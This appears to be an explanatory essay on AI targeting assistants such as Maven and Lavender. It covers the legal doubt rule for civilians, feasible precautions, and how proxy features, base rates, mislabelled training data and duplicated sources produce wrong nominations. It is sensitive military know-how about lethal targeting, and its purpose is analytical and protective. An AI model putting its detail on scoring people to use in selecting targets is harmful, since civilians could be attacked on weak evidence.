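# How an AI targeting assistant should handle doubt about whether a person may be attacked

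## What a targeting assistant does and where doubt about a person arises

A targeting assistant is an AI decision support system that helps people find, classify or locate possible targets, while a human decides whether to attack. Armed forces want such systems because drones, satellites and intercepted communications produce far more material than analysts can look through. Some of that material concerns individual people. Under the law of armed conflict, a person is a lawful target only if they are a combatant, a fighter of an armed group, or a civilian who is directly participating in hostilities. Civilians participate directly when they commit specific hostile acts, and they lose protection for as long as those acts last. Someone who is out of the fight, for instance through surrender or wounds, is not a lawful target. When a person's status is in doubt, the attacker must consider that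 person a civilian (the doubt rule), so an assistant that proposes people as targets needs a way to handle doubt.

Targeting is only one use of AI decision support systems. Renato Wolf's *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025) uses a definition of these systems from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Geneva Academy. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making* defines them as computerized tools that use AI to collect, combine and analyse large bodies of data, and that help people at different levels of the chain of command with decision tasks. Militaries had decision aids long before AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) explains that the older aids follow fixed rules. For example, they calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and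 speed, and give the same answer every time for the same inputs. The newer systems extract statistical patterns from data, so their output about a person is an estimate, even when the screen shows it as a plain label.

Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it acts on its estimate by selecting targets and applying force to them without human intervention. A targeting assistant nominates a person, meaning it proposes that the person be treated as a target, and a human then accepts or rejects the nomination. Diplomats have spent most of their effort on autonomous weapons, with modest results. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes a watered-down agreement in November that left open whether future measures would be binding. On decision support, the ICRC has told the United Nations that such tools must support human decision-making rather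 than hinder or replace it. This is hard to ensure because, as Nadibaidze and colleagues point out, having a human in the loop does not guarantee the quality of the human's involvement. An operator who approves every nomination without looking at the evidence has, in practice, left the decision to the software.

### The Maven Smart System

Outsiders probably know more about the US military's Maven Smart System than about any other targeting assistant. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 and first used to process drone video that nobody had time to watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data analytics company Palantir replaced it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map-based screen that combines drone video, radar, signals intelligence,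 documents and other sources. The version that US Central Command ran in 2024 drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around whatever they classify as a potential target, and analysts validate the labels. From the same screen, a user can select a detected target, compare the available aircraft or other weapons by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch its effects. Language models let analysts ask questions in ordinary English.

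The system also changes how much work each person handles. CSIS cites an assessment of army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people, using Maven, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The smaller cell is more efficient, as the assessment notes, but it also has far fewer people to notice a mistake.

By late 2026 Maven was close to standard equipment. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September. A colleague credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. Maven was already in every combatant command in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month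 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to make it a program of record, a formally approved acquisition with a place in the budget. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps extended access across all its echelons on 1 October. The Coast Guard is pursuing it too, according to *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

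It is harder to say how well Maven works. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's computer-vision work in 2022, has claimed that the models match or exceed human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking. The CSIS account is detailed but gives no error rates to check this claim against. Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn* that the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria aided by Maven's algorithms remains classified.

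A yellow box around a truck identifies it only as a truck, perhaps a military one. Whether the driver is a lawful target depends on who the driver is and what the driver is doing, much of which the image doesn't show. Some systems assess people directly. Skynet, a program of the US National Security Agency, reportedly analysed records from Pakistan's mobile phone network and gave individuals a score, high for suspected couriers of terrorist organisations and low for civilians. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that such scores were probably only one part of how US forces identified targets. Press reports describe Israel's Lavender system similarly, though the facts are disputed.

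### Where doubt enters

Wolf breaks the verification of a target into stages, from the legal decision about whom a force may attack down to finding one person on the ground. The division is useful because an error at any stage can lead to an attack on a civilian, even if the other stages are done well. In an invented case that helps distinguish the stages, a man drives a delivery van in a town that an armed group controls, and he may or may not be working for the group.

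Before anyone looks at the driver, lawyers and commanders decide which classes of people the force may attack, such as "active members of the group" or "people transporting munitions for it". Wolf calls this legal qualification and finds few signs that any state uses AI for it or intends to. The doubt at this stage is about the law, such as whether a driver who moves crates for the group, far from any fighting, belongs to a class that the force may attack. A wrong answer exposes every such driver to attack, and better data about any one of them will not reveal the mistake.

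The force then needs a method for deciding whether each person belongs to the class. Soldiers at a checkpoint can do this by looking at people, analysts can use files, and an assistant can use data, with an operator confirming the result. All of these methods have blind spots. The soldiers can see the crates but don't know where the van was last week, while software that runs on phone records can trace last week's movements but can't detect the crates. Wolf adds that the AI method isn't necessarily less accurate. But a commander may not know how often each method errs in this particular town, and so may pick the worse one.

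Whatever the method, someone must choose the features, which are the observable signs it sorts by. If the driver is a lawful target because he is transporting munitions, a sensor that detects him doing so detects the legally relevant fact. Often no such sensor exists, and the assistant has to rely on proxy features, which are observable signs that correlate with being a lawful target but do not make someone one. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's forces, not because of what they wear, so a uniform is a proxy feature. It is a very good one between regular armies that enforce the wearing of uniforms. Changing phones every few months, which media reports list among the signs that Israel used, is a much weaker one. A fighter may do it to avoid surveillance, but a van driver may do it because his phones keep breaking.

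In the next step, classification, the assistant applies the features to the driver, and an operator accepts or rejects the result. Doubt at this stage concerns one particular record. The file may mix up two men with the same name, or the software may malfunction and register a sign that the driver never showed. Wolf describes two ways for the operator to catch such errors. The operator can run a plausibility test, looking at some of the underlying data to judge whether the nomination seems right, or can check a further feature that the software has not used. Either can fail through automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

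Last, the force has to find the driver and confirm that it has found the right man. Soldiers who meet someone face to face usually need only one judgement, either "is this a member of the group?" or "is this the man we are looking for?" An assistant that works from records needs both, because it may classify a person whose whereabouts nobody knows. Wolf observes that established targeting procedures do not reflect this distinction. A tracking system may locate the driver's phone perfectly while his brother is carrying it. The same error can happen with buildings. During the Kosovo war, the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was attacked because the attackers mistook it for a different building, not because they believed the embassy was a military objective.

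These errors compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine in ten nominated people are lawful targets and that the trackers find the right person nine times in ten. If the two kinds of error are independent, the force will be right about both the person's status and his identity in only about 81 cases out of 100, although each team can truthfully report being right 90 per cent of the time. Wolf argues on similar grounds that attackers must take feasible precautions, meaning practicable steps such as verifying a target, at every stage.

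### Counting the errors

People easily confuse measures of accuracy because several different fractions have similar names. The table gives invented numbers for an assistant that has searched a population of 100 people.

| | Nominated | Not nominated | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lawful targets | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Civilians | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Ten of the 100 people are lawful targets, so the base rate, the share of lawful targets in the population being searched, is 10 per cent. The nine civilians whom the assistant nominated are false positives, and the two lawful targets whom it missed are false negatives. The false positive rate, the share of civilians who are nominated, is nine out of 90, or 10 per cent. The wrong-nomination rate, the share of nominated people who are not lawful targets, is nine out of 17, or about 53 per cent. Someone who hears that the assistant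 has "a 10 per cent false positive rate" may well wrongly assume that nine in ten people on the list are lawful targets.

The gap depends heavily on the base rate. If the same assistant, with the same error rates, searches a group in which 50 of 100 people are lawful targets, it will nominate 40 of them and five civilians. The wrong-nomination rate then drops to 11 per cent (five of 45).

Wolf's article uses the phrase "rate of false positives" for two different rates. It first defines the phrase as the rate at which people outside the class of targets are falsely classified as belonging to it, which is the false positive rate. Later it uses the phrase for wrong-nomination rates: two false positives among every ten people classified as targets, and a rate of 1 in 100 where a person who shows all the chosen features is a target with 99 per cent probability. The two kinds of rate can differ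 greatly. In an invented city with a million civilians, a false positive rate of 1 in 100 means that the assistant nominates 10,000 of them, while a wrong-nomination rate of 1 in 100 means one wrongly nominated person for every 100 names on the list. An operator assessing a nomination needs the wrong-nomination rate, preferably for nominations that rest on the same kind of evidence.

### Three responses to doubt

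Suppose the van driver's phone has been in contact with a known fighter but may have changed hands since. Besides nominating the driver or staying silent, an assistant can flag, defer or refuse. If it flags, it passes on the information and states the doubt and the reasons for it, so that the operator sees both the contact and the possible change of owner. If it defers, it withholds a classification and hands the question to a named person, such as an analyst who can find out who has the phone now, or to further collection. If it refuses, it declines to nominate the driver, even if instructed to, and says why.

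## What the law requires when a person's status is in doubt

Whether an assistant should flag, defer or refuse in the van driver's case depends partly on what the law requires of the people who might attack him. Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions and governs wars between states. About 175 states have joined it, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. Just Security's *A Targeting Primer on the Iran War* still describes the protocol's core targeting rules as largely customary law, which binds every state because states generally follow it and accept that they must.

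### From distinction to verification

Article 48 of the treaty requires the parties to a war to distinguish between civilians and combatants at all times, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 50(1) defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to a few similar categories. Under its doubt rule, anyone whose civilian status is in doubt "shall be considered" a civilian.

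Article 52(3) sets a narrower rule for objects. It covers those that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. An attacker who doubts whether the enemy is using such a building for military action must presume that the enemy is not. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, point out in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (Articles of War, 2023) that means of transport fall outside this presumption, because they do not ordinarily serve civilians alone. The benefit of the doubt that the van driver receives therefore may not extend to his van. An assistant that labels vehicles could obscure this difference, because nominating "the van" in practice means nominating the man in it.

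Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection only for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities. A civilian who joins in the fighting is still a civilian in law, so the doubt rule, read literally, covers doubt about whether the driver is a civilian but not doubt about whether he is participating. The current US Law of War Manual closes this gap for American forces by forbidding them to attack a presumed civilian unless the available information, evaluated in good faith, indicates direct participation.

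Article 57 sets out what the people who plan or decide on an attack must do to apply these protections. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not a civilian (Article 57(2)(a)(i)). They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective (Article 57(2)(b)), so they have to keep checking after a nomination is approved. According to Just Security's primer, the duty to verify continues until the attack itself and applies equally to targets that appear suddenly and leave little time. If a commander approves an attack on the driver at dawn, and an analyst learns at noon that someone else now has the phone, the commander must cancel the attack or hold it until the matter is clear.

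### When a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities

The most widely used test for direct participation comes from guidance that the ICRC published in 2009. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) summarise it in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* as three conditions, all of which an act must meet. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects. It must cause that harm directly. It must also be specifically designed to support one side against another.

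Direct causation is the condition that matters most for the van driver. The ICRC requires that the act cause the harm in one causal step, or be an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does. A lookout at an ambush participates directly, even if the ambush would have succeeded without one. Someone who plants a roadside bomb also participates directly, but someone who smuggles its parts does not, even though the bomb could not exist without them. Transporting weapons counts only when it is an integral part of a particular military operation. Under the ICRC's test, the driver is therefore a lawful target while he is bringing ammunition to a firing position, but not while he is moving the same crates between two warehouses far from any fighting. A sensor that detects the crates cannot distinguish the two journeys without information about where he is going and why.

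The US Manual defines direct participation more loosely. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, cites a passage that includes acts that substantially help an adversary to "conduct or sustain combat operations". Two members of Congress, Dick Durbin and Sara Jacobs, warned that this could make civilian oil refinery workers targets. Some examples in the Manual support a narrower reading, and Just Security's primer cites the Manual when it treats general war production and economic support as too remote to count as direct participation. The Defense Department left this ambiguity in place when it revised other parts of the Manual in 2023.

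States also disagree about how long participation lasts when a civilian does it repeatedly. Suppose the driver carries ammunition to the front every Friday. On a narrow view, he regains protection each time he goes home, while on a broader view, the series of trips counts as one long participation. An assistant that finds this pattern in his phone records has a reason to look at him on Fridays, but whether he may lawfully be attacked on a Tuesday depends on which view the force holds.

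### Fighters of armed groups, and people out of the fight

Soldiers are lawful targets at any time, even when asleep, because of their status alone. The same is widely accepted for members of organised armed groups, but which members it covers is disputed. The ICRC limits the category to people with a "continuous combat function", meaning those whose lasting role in the group is to take a direct part in hostilities. On this view, a group's accountant or recruiter remains a civilian. The United States and others dispute the limit and treat membership as sufficient. Opponents of the limit commonly argue that it favours irregular groups, because it protects an armed group's cook while an army's cook is a lawful target. Supporters reply that armed groups seldom issue uniforms or keep membership rolls, so what a person does is a more reliable guide.

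An assistant has to find out different things depending on which side of this dispute its force takes. If intercepted documents prove that the van driver is on the group's payroll, that may be enough for a force that goes by membership. A force that follows the ICRC still has to establish what he is paid to do, and more payroll data will not help. The same evidence can leave one force with almost no doubt and another with a great deal, so a commander needs more than a nomination that reads only "member, high confidence."

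Police officers are generally civilians, according to Just Security's primer, unless the state has incorporated them into its armed forces or they participate directly in hostilities. An armed officer in uniform can look much like a soldier on camera, and the incorporation may exist only in a decree or a chain of command.

Article 41 separately protects people who are out of the fight. Nobody may attack a person whom they recognise, or in the circumstances should recognise, as having surrendered, being in enemy hands, or being unable to defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. The protection ends if the person commits a hostile act or tries to escape, so a wounded soldier who keeps firing remains a lawful target. The doubt rule helps little here, because a wounded soldier is not a civilian and there may be no doubt about that. Records also help little, because a file that correctly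 lists a man as a fighter will look the same after he has been shot and has dropped his rifle. Someone therefore has to observe him at the time of the attack.

### Why the drafters wrote "considered"

Under the treaty, attackers in doubt must "consider" a person a civilian, but they must "presume" that a school is not in military use. Nasu and Watts conclude from the records of the diplomatic conference that the drafters deliberately removed "presumed" from Article 50(1) to avoid confusion with a rule about captives. Under that rule, Article 45(1), a captured person who took part in the fighting and claims to be a prisoner of war is presumed to be one until a tribunal decides otherwise. Such a presumption suits a detention camp, where there is time for a hearing, but soldiers in combat have no tribunal at hand. Several delegations had also asked for a text that a soldier could readily understand.

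On this account, the drafters wanted only to stop unscrupulous forces from denying civilians their protection and to end the habit of shooting people before checking who they were. Nasu and Watts cite a commentary by Bothe, Partsch and Solf, which describes the practical effect as a duty to act honestly on the information available and not on speculation. The rule for objects kept the stronger verb. Some delegations tried to exempt buildings in the zone where opposing forces meet but failed, even though the conference's rapporteur had warned against requiring something that armies were unlikely to do.

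### How states read the rule

No state appears to read "in case of doubt" as "in case of any doubt at all". Voss writes that no authority or scholar currently claims that a commander must hold fire whenever some doubt remains. Some doubt nearly always remains in war, especially when people wear no uniform. The governments that accept the doubt rule differ over how much doubt triggers it.

When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty, it stated that it would apply the rule only in cases of "substantial doubt", and that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. Under Norway's military manual, the commander decides by weighing the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking and the importance of the attack at that moment. The Danish manual has a section on cases where the presumption does not apply, and Australia's describes the rule as giving a person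 the benefit of the doubt.

Under Norway's approach, the same doubt can lead to different answers. In an invented example, a van that intelligence suggests contains a bomb is accelerating towards a crowded checkpoint. A Norwegian commander could accept considerable doubt, because many people may die if the force waits. If the van is parked outside the driver's house and nobody expects it to move until morning, the same doubt counts much more heavily against attacking, since the force loses little by watching it overnight. A British commander could reach the same results by different reasoning. The duty to protect the soldiers at the checkpoint counts against waiting, while at the house the commander must still take feasible precautions, which may well include overnight surveillance. None of these texts expresses doubt as a percentage.

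### The American reversal

The United States rejected a presumption of civilian status for decades. In 1985 the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the doubt rule for persons gave extra protection to guerrillas, who might benefit from passing as civilians. The first edition of the Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, published in 2015, repeated the objection. The department maintained that customary law contained no such presumption for persons or objects, and that no rule prevented commanders from acting on the information they had in doubtful cases. But it prohibited attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations".

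In July 2023 the department reversed its position. Caroline Krass, then its general counsel, announced in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that the new text described a "legal duty" to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Geoffrey Corn quotes the key paragraph in Articles of War's *What's In a Presumption?*. Commanders must exercise professional judgement and have an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective, and they may not attack on mere speculation. The department declined to set a fixed standard of proof. Much as in Norway's weighing, what is reasonable depends on circumstances such as the time and resources available, the danger to civilians from a mistake, the danger to friendly forces and the military advantage expected.

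Corn argues that the strength of a presumption depends on how much information is needed to overcome it. Jurors are told how strong the proof of guilt must be to overcome the presumption of innocence, but the standard for commanders is "good faith", which normally refers to a state of mind. Corn asks whether a commander who sincerely believes a target is lawful, when no reasonable commander would, breaks the law by attacking it. Voss reads the Manual as requiring the belief to be both sincere and reasonable. This seems the better reading, since the ban on speculation would otherwise have no effect. An operator who trusts a targeting assistant's high score because the software has always seemed good may be sincere, but whether that trust is reasonable depends on what the operator and the operator's superiors know about the software's errors.

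The 2023 text appears to remain in force in late 2026. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, an analysis of a US strike in February, cites the paragraph as the department's current position, and the latest entries in Just Security's *Law of War Manual*, a running list of articles on the subject, announce no new edition. The institutions responsible for applying the text have changed more. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) accuses Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, of deliberately weakening legal protections. Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force and abolished the "civilian environment teams" that were meant to limit harm to civilians. The paragraph will protect fewer people if fewer lawyers can insist that it be followed.

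### The dispute over the presumption

The late W. Hays Parks, a combat veteran and Pentagon lawyer who contributed to drafts of the Manual, called the treaty's presumption a refusal to recognise the realities of combat. Charles Dunlap, a retired air force general, illustrates this complaint with an example in Duke University's *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters*. A young sergeant leads her unit into a hostile town where a crowd is milling about. She senses that something is wrong, but she has learned that she must legally start by presuming that everyone there is a civilian. Dunlap fears that the presumption will dull the wariness that keeps soldiers alive. He also wonders whether she would even be allowed to point her rifle at the crowd while she finds out who they are.

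The critics' other main concern is the incentive a presumption gives the defender. A defender knows what each building is for and who its fighters are, while an attacker often has to guess. In its report on the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon objected that a presumption shifts the burden of establishing these facts from the defender to the attacker. Fighters can then benefit from the attacker's caution by dressing as civilians, which endangers the civilians around them. In 2015 the Pentagon gave this as a reason why a presumption might increase harm to civilians.

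Nasu and Watts object more to how the department wrote the presumption. The treaty's doubt rule applies when the signs about a person are mixed. The American presumption applies before any doubt has arisen, so soldiers must, in effect, start by seeing everyone and everything around them as civilian. They conclude that the United States, which never joined the treaty, has adopted a stricter rule than the treaty's members have. Brian Cox, a retired army lawyer, reaches almost the opposite conclusion in Articles of War's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*. He argues that the presumption merely restates the definition of a civilian, and suggests that practitioners may do best to ignore it. The two complaints are hard to reconcile fully.

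Krass defended the change, saying that the revised Manual leaves commanders free to act quickly on a good-faith assessment, even in high-intensity fighting, and that protecting civilians is both a moral necessity and a strategic imperative. Michael Meier, a senior army adviser on the law of war, argued that the new text reflects what American forces already did, brings the United States into line with its allies and corrects a misstatement of the law. The evidence on existing practice is mixed. The army's field manual did require soldiers to treat people whose status was in doubt as civilians, but Cox notes that it presented this as a policy stricter than the law required.

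The two camps disagree less than their wording suggests. Dunlap insists on a fact-based decision before every attack, so his rule also protects a person about whom the force knows nothing. Voss thinks the old and new texts probably require the same evidence for an attack, but that a protective starting point may influence how people deal with doubt. Dunlap's case is also strongest for a sergeant who has seconds to react and weakest for analysts working through a list of names. A targeting assistant that searches phone records mostly does work like the analysts', where a presumption is useful because it keeps a person off the target list when their file is empty or contradictory.

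### Customary law and civil wars

Additional Protocol I covers international armed conflicts. Additional Protocol II, which covers civil wars, protects civilians unless and for such time as they participate directly in hostilities (Article 13(3)), but it has no doubt rule. In a civil war, therefore, the doubt rule binds a force as international law only if it is customary law. This matters for targeting assistants because the systems that reportedly scored individual people, such as Skynet and Lavender, were used to look for members of armed groups.

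Nasu and Watts call the customary status of the rule unsettled. To prove a custom, one must show that states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. States rarely reveal how they choose targets, and most are bound by the treaty anyway, so their behaviour is weak evidence of a separate custom. The ICRC's study of customary law does not list the doubt rule among its formal rules, though its commentary is sympathetic to it. The American reversal is some evidence that the rule is customary, because the department now derives the presumption from the principle of distinction. In *A Commentary on the Amendments* (Articles of War, 2023), William Boothby, a former senior lawyer in Britain's Royal Air Force, is confident that the rule for objects is customary. He finds the Manual's wording on the status of both doubt rules noticeably cautious.

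The surrounding rules are more firmly established. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* describes distinction as binding on all states and treats the ban on attacking civilian objects as customary in civil wars too. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* also regards the duty to verify as customary. A government that denied the doubt rule in a civil war still could not justify attacking a person whose status it had only guessed.

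### What "feasible" means

Feasible precautions are those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances of the time, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. The United Kingdom adopted this definition when it ratified the treaty, and Boothby calls it generally accepted. It does not require every imaginable precaution. Troops under fire may have time for only a glance, while the planners of an attack next week may have satellites, informants and analysts. The American Manual now lists examples, such as observing the target with surveillance aircraft and reviewing already approved targets at reasonable intervals or when new information arrives.

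A strike on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, illustrates what can happen without such a review. Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 165 people. According to Just Security's analysis, a preliminary US inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although the two had been separate since some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed the fence and the playground. Because the building was stationary and the images were easy to get, it is hard to argue that a check wasn't feasible. Investigators have examined whether AI tools passed on the outdated label, though officials consider this unlikely. Membership lists also go out of date, and satellite images can't show that a man left an armed group ten years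 ago.

Which precautions are feasible also depends on what a force knows about its own weaknesses. The 2023 Manual classes measures against cognitive bias, such as training and red-teaming (having colleagues attack one's conclusions), as good practice beyond what the law requires. Boothby disagrees. In his view, if a force knows that a bias leads to mistaken identifications and that certain measures reduce it, the legal duty to take feasible precautions includes those measures. By the same reasoning, a force that knows automation bias leads its operators to approve nominations too readily would have a legal duty to address it.

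### Who must comply, and with what

These duties bind people and states, not programs. Article 57 is addressed to those who plan or decide upon an attack. A program cannot hold an honest belief or answer for a mistake before a court, and Just Security's analysis of the Minab strike concludes that forces cannot delegate legal responsibility for verification to an algorithm. Commanders may rely on information from machines, as they do on reports from scouts, but Völkerrechtsblog notes that relying on intelligence services doesn't relieve a commander of responsibility. Responsibility may also extend beyond the person who approves the attack. Discussing automated defences against very fast weapons, Boothby provisionally concludes that the duty of good faith also applies to those who procure, develop, test, install and monitor such systems. The developers of a targeting assistant should presumably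 owe at least as much. States must also review the legality of new weapons before using them.

Every reading of the law, including the American one of 2015, sets at least these requirements. The decision-maker must have actual information, not just speculation, that the person is a lawful target. They must honestly believe it after considering the available information, including any evidence against it, and must take practicable steps to check. If it becomes apparent that the person is not a lawful target, they must stop the attack. In the van driver's case, a past call to a known fighter, from a phone that may have changed hands, is not enough to meet these requirements. A commander who has time to find out who holds the phone must do so before attacking.

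## Choosing the evidence: from legal categories to observable signs

A call from the van driver's phone to a known fighter is a poor reason to attack the driver, but an assistant that works from phone records may have little other evidence. Sensors and databases record calls, movements and images, not the categories lawyers use, such as "fighter" and "direct participation in hostilities". Someone therefore has to choose which observable signs the assistant will treat as evidence that a person belongs in one of those categories.

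### Deciding facts and proxies

Wolf calls a feature "legally determinative" if it is the fact that makes someone a lawful target, such as transporting munitions for an armed group. That fact is hard to detect in the van driver's case because, under the ICRC's test, transport counts only when it is an integral part of a specific operation. The assistant would have to establish that the crates contain munitions, that he is carrying them for the group, and that they are on their way to a particular fight. A camera may establish the first of these. If the assistant then reports "munitions transport", it is using the crates as a proxy for the other two.

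When software looks for the deciding fact itself, the main risk is that it detects the fact wrongly, and Wolf notes that a sharper image or more computing time may help. Using a proxy adds the risk that the inference from the proxy to the fact is wrong, which a better camera can't reduce. The assistant may be right that the driver changed his phone in March and still be wrong about whether he may be attacked.

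Where fighters wear no uniform, a single proxy is rarely strong enough, so designers combine several weak ones into what Wolf calls a composite proxy feature. In Wolf's hypothetical example, each of ten signs alone barely raises the probability that a person is a lawful target, but someone who shows all ten has a 90 per cent probability of being one. For someone who shows nine, the probability may be 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which sign is missing. Lavender reportedly combined signs such as shared chat groups and frequent changes of phone in roughly this way.

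Adding up weak signs works only if the signs are independent, and in a war they often aren't. A family that flees a bombardment changes its address, buys new SIM cards and joins large chat groups to look for food and missing relatives. All three signs look suspicious, but they have the same innocent cause. A model trained on data from before the bombardment will have learned that this combination is rare among civilians. If nominations jump in the districts where displaced people have gathered, this is a likely reason.

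### Why a good proxy can be weak evidence about one person

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, 200 are fighters. Half of the fighters have changed phones in the past three months, compared with 5 per cent of the civilians, so the sign is ten times as common among fighters. The people who show it are 100 fighters and 490 civilians. Knowing that someone has changed phones therefore raises the probability that they are a fighter from 2 per cent to about 17 per cent, but about five in six people who show the sign are still civilians.

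Even the 17 per cent is an average for the group, and the probability for any one member may be different. Suppose 90 of the 590 are market traders who resell used phones, and only one of those traders is a fighter. The probability is then about 1 per cent for a trader and about 20 per cent for each of the other 500. If the van driver trades in phones at weekends, the assistant's figure is far too high for him, although it is right on average. More data of the same kind won't correct this, because phone records don't show why somebody changed phones. An analyst who looks for other reasons why the driver changed phones may find the explanation in an afternoon.

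Proxies also become less reliable over time. Wolf points out that many fighters deliberately avoid showing reliable signs. Once they learn that changing phones attracts attention, they can stop, while the traders will carry on as before. Changing phones then becomes steadily worse evidence that someone is a fighter, even though the software hasn't changed.

### What the training examples teach

A model learns which signs matter from examples that people have labelled "fighter" or "civilian". If those people use "fighter" loosely, they may label police officers or civil defence workers as fighters, although they are generally civilians. Press reports allege that this happened with Lavender's training data. The model then partly learns to recognise signs of public employment, such as regular shifts, calls to a ministry and a salary from the authorities, so it will nominate firefighters who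 have never used a weapon.

Ordinary testing can miss the error, because the test examples usually carry the same labels. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant nominates 100 people and 80 of them are labelled "fighter". The wrong-nomination rate appears to be 20 per cent. If 20 of those 80 are police and civil defence workers who may not be attacked, the true rate is 40 per cent. To find such errors, someone has to take a sample of the people labelled "fighter" and check each person's job and the reason for the label. A label that nobody can explain is a warning sign, as is a cluster of nominations around a fire station. It also helps to have two people label the same sample independently. If they often disagree, the definition is probably too vague for a model to learn.

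The definition may also change after the model is trained. Suppose a force trains its assistant on people whose lasting role is to fight, then later uses it to find "all members", including recruiters and accountants. Lawyers may dispute whether the force may attack the recruiters, but the technical problem arises either way. The training data included no labelled recruiters, and the model's scores still measure how much a person resembles a fighter. To find these additional people, operators will probably accept lower scores, which will also bring in more civilians with no link to the group. The error rate developers measured before the change no longer applies.

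The sign of a widened definition is a rise in nominations that no new intelligence explains. A more dependable check is to compare the written definition used for labelling, if the developers kept it, word for word with the one in the current order. If the two differ, the force is in effect using a new assistant that hasn't been tested.

### Sex and age

In Wolf's example of the ten signs, one sign can count against a nomination. A person who shows nine incriminating signs has a 90 per cent probability of being a lawful target, but the probability falls to 0.1 per cent if that person is also a woman. Such a drop could be realistic for an armed group with almost no women. A less comfortable consequence is that being a man must then raise the probability.

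In the invented town, suppose that half of the adults are men and that all 200 fighters are among them. Knowing that someone is a man then raises the probability that he is a fighter from 2 to 4 per cent, so 96 out of 100 men are civilians. Age may also narrow the search, but most men of fighting age in most towns are not fighting, and neither sex nor age makes anyone a lawful target. Their effect is also hidden when a model adds them to other weak signs, and they can lift a man over the nomination threshold when an otherwise identical record would leave a woman below it.

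Developers can detect this by running the same file twice with only the sex or the age changed. If the nomination disappears, it depended on that field. Deleting the field does not fully solve the problem, because a model can often infer sex from a person's workplace or contacts. A defensible rule is to let sex or age raise doubt about a nomination but never make up for missing evidence in support of one. The force will miss some women who fight, which is a real military disadvantage. The rule still fits the law better than the alternative, because the law protects a person when there is doubt about whether they may be attacked.

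### One source in several records

Two reports that agree are stronger evidence than one, provided that they come from different sources. If one informant tells two agencies that the van driver works for the group, an assistant that reads both reports may treat them as confirming each other. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in ten men in the district is a fighter, and that the informant is four times as likely to name a given fighter as a given civilian. One report raises the probability that the driver is a fighter from 10 to 31 per cent. Counting the same report twice raises it to 64 per cent, and counting it three times to 88 per cent, although the force has learned nothing new.

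Copies are seldom word for word, but they tend to share odd details, such as a misspelt name, a wrong street number or an unusual phrase. An analyst who finds such a detail in two reports should trace both back to the person or sensor that first made the observation. The hardest copies to spot may be those of the assistant's own output. If it nominates the driver in May, an analyst may write "previously assessed as a member" in the driver's file, and in June the assistant may treat that note as new evidence.

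### Phones, profiles and translations

A phone record tracks a phone, which may change hands. If the driver gives his old handset to his brother, the calls to the fighter may belong to one man and the next month's movements to the other, but the file will attribute both to one person. A change of user usually leaves signs, such as a different overnight location, a shift in regular contacts, or a different voice on the line. An assistant can watch for the first two, but someone has to listen to the calls to detect the third.

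Reporting on Israel's intelligence work suggests how easily a profile can pick up the wrong material. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, report that by March 2024 the Israeli military's use of the two companies' technology had risen to nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of October 2023. Much of this use was for transcription and translation, and analysts can check the output against Israel's own targeting systems. An intercepted call in a person's profile comes with the time, names and numbers, but analysts have to take an extra step to hear the audio or read a translation.

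The full Associated Press report describes two errors that an Israeli intelligence officer said he had caught. In one, the system had treated a list of high school students as potential militants. Several people's profiles had an attached spreadsheet, titled "finals" in Arabic, with at least 1,000 names from an exam list in one part of Gaza. The officer said the spreadsheet was the only incriminating evidence in those files, and that the students could have been wrongly flagged if he had not noticed. To have a chance of finding the mistake, a reviewer had to open the spreadsheet and ask what it showed, because a score alone would not have revealed it.

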